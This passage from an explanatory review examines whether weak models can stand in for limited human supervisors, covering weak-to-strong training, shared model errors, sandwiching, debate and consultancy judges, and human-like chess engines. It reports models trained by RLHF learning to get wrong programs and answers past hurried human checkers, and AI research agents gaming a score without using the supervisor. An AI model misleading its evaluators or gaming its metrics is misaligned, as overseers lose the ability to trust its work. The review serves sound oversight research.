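For multiple-choice questions, the stricter measure also has to account for models picking the same wrong answer by luck. If two models each get 60% of four-option questions right, then by chance both will be right on 36% of questions and both wrong on 16%. When both are wrong and choose among the wrong options at random, they will pick the same one a third of the time. This adds 5.3 percentage points, so the expected agreement is 41.3%. If they give the same answer on 70% of questions, their agreement beyond chance is (0.700 − 0.413) / (1 − 0.413), or about 0.49.

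Goel and colleagues use this kind of correction in their measure, CAPA, but with probabilities in place of single answers. For each question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option *o* and add up the products:

agreement = Σ *p*<sub>1</sub>(*o*) · *p*<sub>2</sub>(*o*)

This is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the models' probabilities would be the same. Its average over all questions replaces the simple count of matching answers.

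Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure. They counted how often two models chose the same answer on the questions both got wrong. This is easy to understand, but it leaves out questions that only one model got wrong, so two models that seldom fail on the same questions could still have a high score.

### The weak-to-strong experiment, step by step

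Burns and colleagues ran their experiment as follows:

1. They split the data for a task in half and fine-tuned a small model on the correct answers to the first half. This model was the weak supervisor.
2. The small model labelled the second half, making some mistakes.
3. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels and tested it against the correct answers.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. They called this result the ceiling.

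The main result is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 10 / 20, or 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

All the language models belonged to the GPT-4 family and had the same general architecture and pretraining data. The computation used to pretrain them varied by a factor of about ten million. The results depended heavily on the task:

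| Task | What the models had to predict | Gap recovered with plain training | With additional methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Yes-or-no answers on ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects | About half, for GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 | Nearly 80% with the confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | The best first move | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the gap in size was small | Higher when models of intermediate size passed the labels up in stages |
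| Reward modelling | Which chatbot answer people prefer | Roughly 10%, and almost never over 20% | About 30–40% with extra training on the chat texts and ideal stopping |

The confidence loss is a change to the training target that lets the student trust its own opinion. The student normally learns to match the supervisor's label. With the confidence loss, it learns to match a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own verdict

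The verdict is 1 for yes and 0 for no. For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's verdict, rose to 0.75 early in training. If the supervisor thought "yes" was 30% likely but the student leaned strongly towards "yes", the target would be 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, and training would push the student further towards its own answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, which makes sense because it helps only if the student's judgement is better than the supervisor's.

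Plain training did worst on reward modelling, which is a bad sign because that task is the closest to real oversight. Developers use reward models to train chatbots on human preferences. The improved figure of 30–40% is also partly artificial, because it depends on stopping training when the student does best on the correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman model wouldn't have.

### Equal accuracy with different mistakes

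Burns and colleagues also checked how much their results depended on the kind of mistakes that small models make. They took the correct labels for a task and made some of them wrong, always the same number as the small model got wrong. The supervisors therefore had identical accuracy, and differed only in which labels were wrong:

- the ones that the small model really got wrong
- a random selection
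- those for the longest questions
- those for the shortest questions
- those that the ceiling model was least sure about
- those that the ceiling model was most confidently right about.

On the three tasks shown, the gap recovered varied widely with the kind of error. When the errors were random, the student often kept improving throughout training, because it learned the task without learning the errors. When the errors fell on the longest questions, the student quickly learned the false pattern. The small model's real errors produced a mixture of the two, with the student often improving at first and then beginning to copy its supervisor.

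This is strong evidence that a stand-in for this experiment needs more than the right score. If we replaced the small model with an equally accurate person, the student could do much better or much worse.

In a simpler version, the researchers could control exactly how easy the errors were to copy. They recorded a medium-sized model's internal activity as it read science questions and treated the recording as a long list of numerical features. The supervisors were simple classifiers that used only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 features, while the student could use them all. The student could therefore copy any supervisor perfectly, and it was little more accurate than the supervisor that taught it. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' errors with the same number of random ones, the student became far more accurate than its labels.

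They then combined the two kinds of error by adding random mistakes to the 300-feature supervisor's labels. The student was almost as accurate as the supervisor's original labels, because it filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to every question stating whether the supervisor had judged the answer correct and asking what the student thought. The student could then match its training labels perfectly by repeating the supervisor's opinion. Average recovery fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. Recovery with the confidence loss varied a lot between tasks, and there were still real gains on several.

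In practice, nobody would write the supervisor's opinion into the prompt, but a model that could predict that opinion from the question alone would have the same information. Future models may be able to predict human supervisors' opinions this way.

In the ordinary experiments, larger students repeated fewer of a small supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, which is surprising because they had trained on the same labels and had more capacity to learn the mistakes. The confidence loss reduced the copying further. The students still copied some errors. On language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have raised the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end.

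So the good results on language tasks depend partly on large language models having difficulty learning small ones' mistakes. It is uncertain whether large models would also have difficulty learning people's mistakes.

### Why the type of mistake matters in theory

Most theories of weak-to-strong learning start from the idea that a student improves on its teacher when it can't or doesn't learn all of the teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations for this from earlier work. The student may have more capacity than the teacher, its training may penalise complicated solutions more heavily, or training may stop before the student has learned the errors.

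Some of these theories predict the size of the gain from how much the trained student still disagrees with its teacher, a quantity called misfit. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the general form as

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

where ε is a remainder that depends on the theory's assumptions. If a teacher has an error of 10, the misfit is 4 and ε is 1, the student's error is at most 7. A student that copies its teacher perfectly has a misfit of zero, so the formula promises it no improvement. The formula is only useful if ε is small, and the paper notes that earlier analyses often assumed that the student was able to represent the correct solution. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) adds that such abstract theories typically don't guarantee that ordinary training would find the better solution.

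Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, apply the idea directly to teachers with equal scores. They study simple students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels they train on. In the main case, a student learns whatever part of the labels it is able to represent and ignores the rest, so its average squared error is

student's error = *A* + (the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent)

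where *A* is the error that would remain even if all the labels were correct. In one of their examples, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in both of two cases, but the student ends up with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. We get numbers like these if *A* is 2 and the teacher's error consists of a part of size 4 and a part of size 1. A student that can represent only the small part ends up with 2 + 1 = 3, and one that can represent only the large part ends up with 2 + 4 = 6.

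Li and Cai also prove that researchers can't always tell which case they are in without correct answers, however much unlabelled data they have. They construct two situations in which the teachers' labels and the students' predictions are the same and only the correct answers differ. Training on the first teacher's labels produces a student whose squared error is 3 lower than the teacher's in one situation and 1 higher in the other.

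The proofs cover only linear students, and fine-tuning a language model is not linear, but they describe what happened with Burns and colleagues' 300-feature supervisor quite well. They also suggest that researchers can't predict whether a small model or a person would make the better teacher just by comparing their labels. Researchers would also need correct answers to at least some of the questions, and to know which mistakes the student tends to learn.

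### The analogy as an argument

The analogy behind the experiment, that a small model is to a large model as a person is to a superhuman one, needs something like these premises:

1. When people supervise tasks beyond their ability, they will make the kinds of mistakes that small models make.
2. A superhuman model will find people's mistakes as hard to copy as large models find small models' mistakes.
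3. A superhuman model's abilities will be as easy to bring out as GPT-4's were in the experiment.
4. Therefore, methods that help a large model outperform a small supervisor will help a superhuman model outperform a human one.

Burns and colleagues question all three premises, but their main concerns are about the second and third, and they ran extra tests on both.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" questions premise 2 because a superhuman model may be far better at imitating people than GPT-4 was at imitating small models, and it responds to this objection with tests of easily copied errors. The confidence loss helped somewhat even when the supervisor's opinion was in the prompt, but the recovery was only 0.046, which is close to zero. The tests therefore mostly support the objection. If premise 2 is false, the results on language tasks are too optimistic, perhaps by a lot.

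They doubt premise 3 because the pretraining data contains human-level answers. GPT-4 had probably read science questions much like the ones in the experiment, along with the correct answers. Its pretraining data also included chess games, all by players rated 1800 or higher, so it had seen a lot of strong play before a weak supervisor trained it. In some cases, students with much weaker supervisors did worse at chess puzzles than the same model with no puzzle training. A superhuman model can't have read superhuman answers, because nobody has written them, so its best abilities may be harder to bring out.

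Burns and colleagues replied to this with an experiment on images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were built on DINO models, which had learned from images without labels and so had never been trained to classify them. The researchers kept the DINO models fixed and trained a simple classifier on top of each one, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images. They tested each classifier on another 10,000 images.

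| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Accuracy with correct labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ResNet-50 version | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO, ViT-B/8 version | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The students clearly outperformed their supervisor, so weak supervision can work even when a model hasn't seen labelled examples of the task. This answers part of the objection. But the categories were ordinary objects and animals, which look different from one another, and a model that learns from images is likely to learn to tell them apart. The difference between programs with and without a subtle security flaw may be less natural for a model to learn, even if it could work out which programs have one. The experiment also doesn't test premise 2, because DINO had no practice at predicting AlexNet's mistakes.

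Testing Premise 1 requires data from people, and the paper has little of it. One appendix compares question difficulty as measured by GPT-4's ratings, human ratings and the confidence of weak models. These measures matched fairly well for reasoning tasks such as competition mathematics, but not for some of the language tasks. GPT-4 often rated longer questions as harder, but they may have been easier for small models because they provided more context. This at least suggests that the questions that are hard for a small model aren't always the ones that others rate as hard.

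### Mistakes grow more alike as models improve

Several large comparisons have found that language models share far more mistakes than chance would produce, and that better models share more of them.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. CAPA, their measure of agreement beyond chance, rose steadily with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the rise was not mainly due to better models having only the hard questions left to get wrong.

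Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with more than 350 models. They used answers from two public leaderboards and ratings of job applicants' CVs:

| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. A shared architecture added another 8 points on HuggingFace. Accuracy still affected agreement after the researchers accounted for company and architecture, most strongly when both models were accurate.

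Comparing the overlap in models' wrong answers with random choice makes it look more unusual than it is, because people who write exam questions try to include tempting wrong answers, and people who don't know the answer often fall for the same ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because one option was especially attractive. These figures show that models' errors aren't independent, but establishing that the errors are peculiar to AI would require a comparison with people who took the same test.

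Wrong answer keys could also make models seem to share mistakes, because good models would all "fail" by giving the right answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this using rough numerical estimates, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. About 5.5% of the answers looked suspect, and removing them changed the shared error by only about 5%. The errors of pairs of small models had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods that give less weight to extreme values. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others.

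Models' forecasting errors show similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research with different questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Removing questions whose outcomes the models might have seen in training left the result almost unchanged.

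If strong models make similar mistakes and weak models make less similar ones, two small models with the same score are less interchangeable than two large ones. The choice of model therefore matters more when researchers want a small stand-in, as they usually do when weakening a model. On the estimation questions, even small models had a lot in common, so the problem will be worse for some tasks than for others.

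A small model may still be a good guide to the *kinds* of mistakes that a larger relative makes. *CritICL* (2026) sorted models' failures into types and ranked the types by frequency. Qwen2.5-1.5B and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B had similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.79, and shared seven of their ten most common types. The rankings could be this similar even if the two models failed on completely different questions. The small model could therefore perhaps be used in an experiment on which kinds of error a checking method misses. But an experiment that trains another model on the small model's labels depends on which particular questions the small model gets wrong.

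### Shared mistakes between teacher and student

The overlap between a supervisor's mistakes and the student's also matters. Goel and colleagues ran the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks and measured how similar each pair was before training. Students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Differences in accuracy explained much of this, since the correlation shrank to −0.35 after the researchers accounted for them.

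A likely reason is that a supervisor with different strengths can teach the student something new. Goel and colleagues tested this on questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. Students answered 42.2% of these correctly, which the researchers attribute to knowledge passing from supervisor to student. Some of it may be luck, because two fine-tuned copies of the same model will probably disagree on borderline questions. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, students answered 71.9% correctly, so most of the benefit still came from abilities the students already had.

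Human supervisors probably share fewer mistakes with a language model than another language model does, particularly one with the same pretraining data, as in the OpenAI experiment. For that reason, small models may be worse teachers than equally accurate people, which would make the experiment too pessimistic. But if future student models can easily predict people's mistakes, the experiment would be too optimistic. We don't know which effect is larger, and we can't find out by matching the small model's accuracy to a person's.

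Overlap in mistakes doesn't explain every failure. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* examined cases where the strong model was confidently wrong and the weak one was unsure. The strong model's variance predicted these cases better than the dependence between the two models' errors did, though that dependence also helped.

Shared mistakes also distort experiments that use a model as a judge, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones. In an example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers to be correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test,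 scoring 51% against 41%. A human judge would have biases too, but there is no reason to expect them to favor the mistakes of Qwen models.

Researchers also can't solve the problem by having several models vote. In the study of Colombian law, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. A panel of models may therefore be a poor stand-in for a panel of people, whose mistakes may be more varied and so cancel out more often.

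### Later weak-to-strong experiments

The basic result has held up well in other models. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, used Qwen1.5-0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 language tasks where there was room for improvement. The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of the 21 tasks, but its average benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. This is consistent with the OpenAI experiment, where the loss had little effect at similar model sizes.

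Goel and colleagues also found gains, but they dispute how to measure them. Their students started at 75.1% accuracy on average and reached 82.5% after training on labels from supervisors with 79.2%. The ceiling models reached 86.3%, so the students recovered about 46% of the gap between supervisors and ceiling, in line with the original result. Goel and colleagues argue that the true ceiling is higher because a student could in principle combine its own knowledge with the supervisor's. They estimate that such a student would reach 89.2%, which would lower the share of the gap recovered to 33%.

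Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) explicitly describes the weak model as a stand-in for humans. In the full account, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong student. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the performance gap between the two models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working on their own for five days, found methods that recovered 97%.

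The best of these methods also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on programming. Another method recovered 75% on mathematics but made the results worse on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, accuracy rose by half a percentage point, which was within the noise. They think they may not have drawn out the model's own preferences well enough, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them. They also say the methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and data.

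The 97% is much better than anyone had achieved by hand, but it is weak evidence about human supervision. The copies of Claude couldn't see the correct answers, but they could submit as many attempts as they liked, see how much of the gap each one recovered, and keep whatever worked. People supervising a superhuman model would have no such score. EleutherAI had raised a similar problem with the whole approach, because even if a model learns the right thing from weak supervision, someone has to confirm it with evidence more reliable than the supervision itself.

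Some of the copies also found ways to score well without using the supervisor. On mathematics, one copy found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and had the student always choose it. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

The method that failed on Claude Sonnet 4 depends on the supervisor's mistakes. It estimates how likely each label is to be wrong, based on the supervisor's confidence and whether the student agrees, then corrects the labels before training. On the original pair of models, it recovered 78% of the gap. If people replaced Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor, the method would have to learn when people are likely to be wrong, and what it had learned about the small model's errors might not apply.

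## Whether weak models fail as limited people do

People who supervise AI systems can be short of knowledge, time or skill, and each shortage leads to different mistakes. For example, someone checking an AI system's summary of a contract can't tell that it leaves out an important clause if she hasn't seen the contract. If she has only three minutes to read the contract, she may look on the wrong page. If she can't follow legal language, she may read the clause and still misunderstand it.

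A stand-in should have the same shortage as the person it represents:

| Shortage | Closest stand-in | Likely mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A model that can't see a text, or never met the subject in training | The model may reason much better or worse than the person |
| Time | A quick check that copies people's shortcuts | People vary their shortcuts, and the check doesn't |
| Skill | A smaller model, or one trained on the work of people at that level | A small model is also weak at things the person does well |

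Lack of time is probably the hardest human limitation to imitate, because a language model can process a whole story at once. Researchers could give the model only part of the story, but a hurried person chooses what to skip, and a persuasive argument can influence that choice.

### Sandwiching

One way to study limited supervisors is to use real people and a model that is more capable than they are but less capable than experts. This design, called sandwiching, comes from Ajeya Cotra's LessWrong post *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Her main example was whether people without medical training could get good medical advice from GPT-3. The model had processed a vast amount of writing about illness, but it tended to answer like a random internet user.

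Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a procedure:

1. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts.
2. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model. They can't consult experts or anything that experts have written.
3. When the non-experts are satisfied, experts check the result.

The non-experts are in roughly the position that everyone would be in with a superhuman system, except that here somebody can find their mistakes.

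Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which people could only chat with the model, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. They tested two of the three shortages. Specialised MMLU exam questions required knowledge that most participants lacked. Participants had five minutes to answer questions from QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words, which was too little time to read the story.

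| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with a simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the model happened to get the same score on the exam questions, but they seem to have been weak at different things. Participants learned to trust the model's facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Working with the model would have helped them much less if it had shared their weaknesses. Some of the improvement probably came from asking better questions, since better prompts also helped the model alone. The experiment didn't count shared errors, so the improvement is only indirect evidence that their weaknesses differed.

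Human participants can also be too capable for these experiments. Bowman and colleagues had five participants for each task, and in each group one person working alone did far better than the others, scoring 84% on the exam questions or 89% on the stories. They excluded these two because they already had the knowledge or skill that participants were supposed to lack. One commenter on Cotra's post suggested taking people who could do a task and giving them too little time or withholding some facts. A skilled reader with a five-minute limit would then also be a stand-in if the experiment is meant to represent a future supervisor who couldn't do the task in any amount of time.

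Researchers still use sandwiching with people. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts try to specify software that a model will write. Ansh suggests replacing the person with a weaker language model that can learn the task from correct answers, provided that no other model trains on them, including the stronger one.

### Hiding the article or using a smaller judge

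Kenton and colleagues replaced the non-experts with models, and their results help distinguish a lack of knowledge from a lack of skill. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and four models of different strengths judged. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when answering alone, both when the researchers hid the debaters' article from the judge and when they hid nothing.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden (text-only tasks) |
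|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro 1.5, same model as the debaters | Better after debate | Worse after debate |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better after debate | No clear difference |
| GPT-3.5 | Better after debate | Slightly better after debate |
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better after debate | Worse after debate |

Debate hurt Gemini Pro 1.5's performance as a judge when it could read the article, but helped when the article was hidden. This makes sense, because debaters can quote facts that the judge is missing. When the judge already has the same information as the debaters, a debate adds only arguments, half of them for the wrong answer. Gemma 7B didn't benefit even when it was missing facts, probably because it was too weak to use the debate.

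All the judges did best when they could read the article themselves. Reading a text can therefore make up for missing knowledge even in a weak model, and debate conveyed the same information less effectively. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also reports that debate did not help a judge whose only disadvantage was lower ability. Claude 2 did no better on exam questions after reading GPT-4's arguments than it did alone.

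These results are discouraging for unskilled supervisors, but a small model may be a poor stand-in for them. Someone who knows little physics may still notice that a debater has dodged a question. Reducing a model's size probably weakens both its knowledge of physics and its ability to weigh arguments. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that developers train models mainly to answer questions directly, which would leave the models with little practice at judging debates. They recommend repeating the work with human judges.

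### People and models on the same debates

Khan and colleagues had done this for the hidden-text case. Their judges chose between two answers to questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't see. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo that could see the story argued for opposite answers, and an automatic checker marked whether their quotations were genuine. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge can question a single model that argues for one answer. That answer is wrong half the time. In the final round, 21 people made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

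| How the judge answered | People | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, without the story | 60% | 48% |
| After a consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| After a debate | 88% | 76% |
| With the full story | About 89% or more (earlier research) | 92.5% |

The methods ranked in the same order for people and the model, but debate's lead over consultancy was 10 points with people and 22 with the model. Debate improved on answering alone by 28 points for both, while consultancy improved on it by 18 points for people and only 6 for the model. Anyone who relied on the model judge would have thought debate's lead over consultancy was more than twice as large as it was with people.

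The poor match on consultancy matters because people already use AI systems in much this way. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a kind of consultancy. The model judge's results made consultancy look nearly hopeless, although people did reasonably well in it.

Khan and colleagues read every case in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. The judge trusted the consultant without plausible evidence in only 14%. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater with the right answer chose poor quotations, and in 25% the judge was inattentive.

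Some of the model judges' weaknesses differed from people's. The models favoured longer arguments, and they sometimes accepted quotations that the checker had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to. GPT-3.5 often changed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, while people showed little of this bias after a debate. Letting the judge ask questions during a debate did not change people's accuracy but lowered the models'.

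People and models also seem to find different debaters persuasive. Khan and colleagues used verdicts by model judges to give each debater a chess-style rating. The chance that one debater beats another is

*P*(win) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

where *d* is the first debater's rating minus the second's. A version of Claude 2.1 had a rating of 79 and a version of GPT-3.5 had −60, so Claude should win about 69% of debates between them. Yet when people judged debates between two copies of each model, the results for Claude and GPT-3.5 were very similar. Khan and colleagues concluded that people and models differ in what persuades them. This is suggestive evidence, because the comparison used people's accuracy and didn't have them judge the two models against each other.

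We can't tell from the accuracy figures whether people and models were wrong about the same questions. After a debate, people were wrong 12% of the time and the model 24%. If we treat each as a single judge, chance alone would make them both right or both wrong on about 70% of questions. Their actual agreement could be anywhere from 64%, if they never failed on the same question, to 88%, if the model failed on every question that people did. Error consistency, which measures agreement beyond chance, could therefore range from −0.19 to 0.60. A table of who got which question wrong would be enough to settle this.

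The experiment is also old. *Human-LLM Deliberation*, from September 2026, relies on studies from 2023 and 2024 to compare consultancy and debate with human and model judges. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4-Turbo, so researchers could probably find one that scores 88% after a debate, as people did. They would also need to check how it scores after a consultancy and which questions it gets wrong.

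### People in a hurry

A stand-in for a hurried person can be very simple if researchers first watch what hurried people do. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had students with programming experience check programs within ten minutes. In a pilot study, the students mostly ran a few easy tests, about 2.4 per program. The researchers therefore built an automatic judge that approved any program that passed the two easiest tests supplied with the problem. Each problem came with 34 tests on average, so this judge was a deliberately weakened version of a much better one.

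The weakened judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person and another. The full set of tests had a correlation of only 0.49 with people's verdicts, so the weakened judge's lower accuracy made it a better stand-in.

Wen and colleagues then used this simple judge in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. The judge provided the approval during training, and people checked the results afterwards. They approved of the trained model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often than the original model's, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

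The trained model learned to exploit a weakness that the stand-in and the people shared. Its wrong programs could pass every test people wrote, even though those tests hadn't appeared in training. The programs were also harder to read, which made people rely more on tests. People spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

The same thing happened when people had three minutes to judge answers to questions about a story. The stand-ins were reward models, which learn from people's judgements. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model trained on judgements about similar questions, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one trained on general chatbot preferences. The judgements about similar questions came from people with no time limit, so a stand-in doesn't need exactly the same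 limitation as its target for training to find a weakness they share.

In Khan and colleagues' consultancies, people failed mostly because the evidence was in a text they couldn't see. Wen and colleagues' readers had the whole story but were persuaded by invented or selective evidence that they had little time to check. A model judge that can't see the text is a more natural stand-in for Khan's participants than for Wen's.

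### Weakened chess engines

Chess gives the clearest test of whether a weakened system fails like a weak person, because websites have recorded hundreds of millions of human games with the players' ratings. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) took about 500,000 positions from games on the website Lichess for each 100-point band of player ratings from 1100 to 1900. They then measured how often a chess program would choose the same move as the human player.

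The researchers weakened two strong chess programs, Stockfish and Leela. Stockfish searches through possible future moves, and they limited how many moves ahead it could look. Leela learns by playing against itself, and they used copies from different stages of its training, much like the checkpoints of a language model. They also trained a new program, Maia, to predict human moves. They trained each of its nine versions on 12 million games by players in one rating band.

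| Program | Best match with human moves | Rating of the players it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, looking 1 move ahead | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, looking 15 moves ahead | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, weakest version tested | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

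Every version of Stockfish predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves. The strongest version was the best at predicting even weak players' moves, though it played far better than they did. One likely reason is that weak players often find good moves too, and a strong engine chooses those.

Leela's early checkpoints matched human play worst of all. The version of Maia trained on the weakest players chose the same move as the strongest Leela in 57% of positions, but agreed with the weakest Leela in only 32%. In chess, an early checkpoint was therefore a worse stand-in for a beginner than the finished program was.

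The researchers didn't match each engine to a human rating, but even an engine and a person of equal strength could blunder at different rates. They define a blunder as a move that lowers a player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Suppose an engine loses 2 points of winning chance on each of 30 moves, while a person plays 27 perfect moves and loses 20 points on each of the other three. Both lose 60 points in total and might have similar ratings, but the person has made three blunders and the engine none.

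Weakened engines and people also make mistakes for different reasons. An engine that searches only a few moves ahead misses a threat just beyond that limit but reliably finds an immediate capture. People can overlook a simple capture and still spot a familiar pattern many moves deep. When Maia searched ahead before choosing a move, its match with human moves fell by 5 to 10 points.

Maia was also better than Leela at predicting blunders, though all the programs predicted less accurately as the human moves got worse. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) found most of the human chess biases it examined in Maia's play. But even though Maia was trained on human games, it didn't show people's reluctance to move pieces backwards when compared with Leela.

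Later programs have improved on these results only slightly. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine versions with a single model that takes the player's rating as an input, and it matches 53.25% of human moves on average. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes how the rating changes the model's processing of the board's features. The rating is in a sense an instruction to play at a certain level, but unlike the prompts for simulated pupils, it refers to real examples in the training data.

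*Otter* (2026) also uses the time on the clock and the history of the game, and reaches 55.23%, compared with 47.61% for a version given only the position. The original Maia project left out moves made with under 30 seconds remaining, so Maia stands in for players who lack skill, not players who are short of time. *Chessformer* (2026) introduced Maia-3, which *Matilda* (2026) calls the most accurate predictor of human moves.

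*Matilda* also notes that these models represent typical players at a given level, not individuals. In earlier work it cites, adapting Maia to one player improved its predictions by 4 to 5 points but required at least 5,000 of that player's games. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) tries to do this with far fewer games. A typical supervisor is probably enough for most safety experiments, though not for one about a panel of different people.

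The chess results suggest that researchers could build a stand-in for human judges by training a model on the verdicts of limited people, but the data would be hard to get. Each version of Maia learned from 12 million games, whereas Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements in their whole project. Reward models are the nearest equivalent, but people's verdicts on AI answers are much scarcer than chess games when researchers also need to know which answers were right.

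### When the stand-in only has to rank methods

Defenders of model judges can reply that choosing between debate and consultancy only requires a judge to rank the two correctly, not to copy human errors. This standard is reasonable, and the evidence is fairly encouraging. Debate beat consultancy with both human and model judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment, and with model judges across all of Kenton and colleagues' tasks.

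But matching the human order once is weak evidence. Three methods can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking would have a one in six chance of matching the human one. The order also depends on who is debating. Kenton and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which debate helped human judges when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4 did.

The size of the lead matters as well. Let *m* be a method's accuracy with a model judge and *h* its accuracy with people. Then, for any two methods A and B,

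*h*<sub>A</sub> − *h*<sub>B</sub> = (*m*<sub>A</sub> − *m*<sub>B</sub>) + [(*h*<sub>A</sub> − *m*<sub>A</sub>) − (*h*<sub>B</sub> − *m*<sub>B</sub>)]

The part in square brackets is the difference between people's advantage over the model with method A and with method B. It is zero if people outperform the model by the same amount with both methods. In Khan and colleagues' results, people did better than the model by 12 points after a debate and 24 points after a consultancy, a difference of 12 points. Debate's lead of 22 points with the model therefore fell to 22 − 12 = 10 points with people. If its lead with the model had been only 8 points, the same difference would have put consultancy 4 points ahead with people.

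A correct ranking is enough when researchers are screening many methods, the differences between methods are large, and people will test the best few before anyone relies on them. The model judge should also be limited in the same way as the judge it stands in for, since hiding an article was enough to reverse the conclusion about debate when Gemini Pro 1.5 was the judge. Small differences between methods are less useful. Kenton and colleagues found that changes such as adding more rounds to a debate had little effect on model judges, but this doesn't show that they would have as little effect on people.

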